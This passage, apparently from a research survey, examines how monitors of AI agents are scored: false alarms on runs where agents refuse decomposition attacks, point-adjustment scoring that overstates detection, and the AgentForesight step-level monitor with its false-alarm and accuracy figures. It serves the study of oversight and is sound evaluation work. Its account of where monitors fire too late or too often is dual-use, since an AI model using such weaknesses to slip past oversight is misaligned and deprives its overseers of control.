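Other alarms were unnecessary because the agent was about to refuse. Pramod and colleagues made versions of the decomposition attacks in which the agent refuses instead of taking its first harmful action. With most of the language models they tested, monitors that judge the agent's action still flagged 28% to 48% of these runs, at thresholds meant to keep false alarms to 10%. Sinha found that activation probes also confuse encountering an attack with acting on it.

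### Crediting a whole span for one hit

Research on anomalies in time series, such as sensor readings, often uses a scoring rule called point adjustment. If a detector flags any point within an anomalous span, the rule counts every point in that span as detected. This is reasonable because one alarm is enough to alert an operator to an incident. But the rule counts one hit as many true positives, while it counts each false alarm only once.

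Suppose a series has 10,000 points, including five anomalous spans of 100 points each. A detector that flags 2% of points at random will, on average, flag 10 anomalous points and 190 normal ones, for an F1 of 0.03.

A detector that flags each point at random with 2% probability has a 1 − 0.98^100, or 87%, chance of flagging at least one point in a given 100-point anomalous span. If it does, point adjustment counts the whole span as detected, so the detector gets credit for an average of about 434 of the 500 anomalous points.

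| Scoring rule | True positives | False positives | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each point separately | 10 | 190 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| Point adjustment | 434 | 190 | 0.70 | 0.87 | 0.77 |
| Each span as one event | 4.3 | 190 | 0.02 | 0.87 | 0.04 |

When each span counts as one event, the detector still rightly gets credit for finding 87% of the incidents, but its precision is 0.02, so nearly all its alarms are false. Oliner and colleagues use node-hours for the same purpose with bursts of log alerts.

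Point adjustment could inflate the scores of agent monitors in the same way. If an attacker controls an agent for 40 steps and the monitor flags only the last one, point adjustment would count all 40 as correctly flagged, although the alarm came too late to prevent any of them.

### Finding the first serious mistake in a run

*AgentForesight* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tests both a monitor's false-alarm rate and how well it locates the error. The monitor reads a run after every step and either lets it continue or raises an alarm that identifies the faulty step and the agent responsible. It has no access to later steps or the final outcome.

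The runs come from groups of agents that cooperate on mathematics, programming and general research tasks. The labels mark the earliest mistake whose correction would have let the task succeed. A "safe" run is therefore one that completed its task, so the results concern reliability rather than dangerous actions.

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-7B, in two stages. They first used pairs of partial runs that differ by one step, training the model to allow the run that ends just before the mistake and raise an alarm on the one that includes it. They then trained it on further examples, with rewards for naming the right step and agent.

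The test set was 15% of the paper's dataset, AFTraj-2K, and each successful run stayed on the same side of the split as the damaged versions made from it. A false alarm in the table is any alarm during a successful run, and step accuracy is the share of failed runs in which the monitor identified the exact step.

| Monitor | False-alarm rate | Step accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| AgentForesight-7B | 2.4% | 59.5% |
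| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 43.2% | 54.0% |

AgentForesight-7B was trained on other runs from AFTraj-2K, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a much larger general-purpose model, had no training on that dataset. Part of AgentForesight-7B's advantage may come from having learned which mistakes count as serious in AFTraj-2K. The test set has only about 345 runs, so a 2.4% false-alarm rate means at most eight false alarms.

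AgentForesight-7B also did well on Who&When, the collection of failed runs on which Advani tested Trajectory Guard. It identified the right step in 57.7% of runs, compared with 38.1% for GPT-4.1. Because Who&When contains only failed runs, it can't be used to check whether the low false-alarm rate carries over to other data.

In a run of ten steps with independent errors, a false-alarm rate of 43.2% per run corresponds to about 5.5% per step, and a rate of 2.4% per run corresponds to about 0.24% per step.

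When failures are common, as task failures can be, the difference in false alarm rates matters more than the small gap in step accuracy. Suppose 300 of 1,000 runs fail. At the measured rates, AgentForesight-7B would locate the mistake in about 179 of them and raise 17 false alarms, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro would locate it in 162 and raise 302. If a monitor for unsafe actions had the same rates as AgentForesight-7B, and 100 of a million runs were unsafe, it would locate the unsafe action in about 60 of them and raise 24,000 false alarms.
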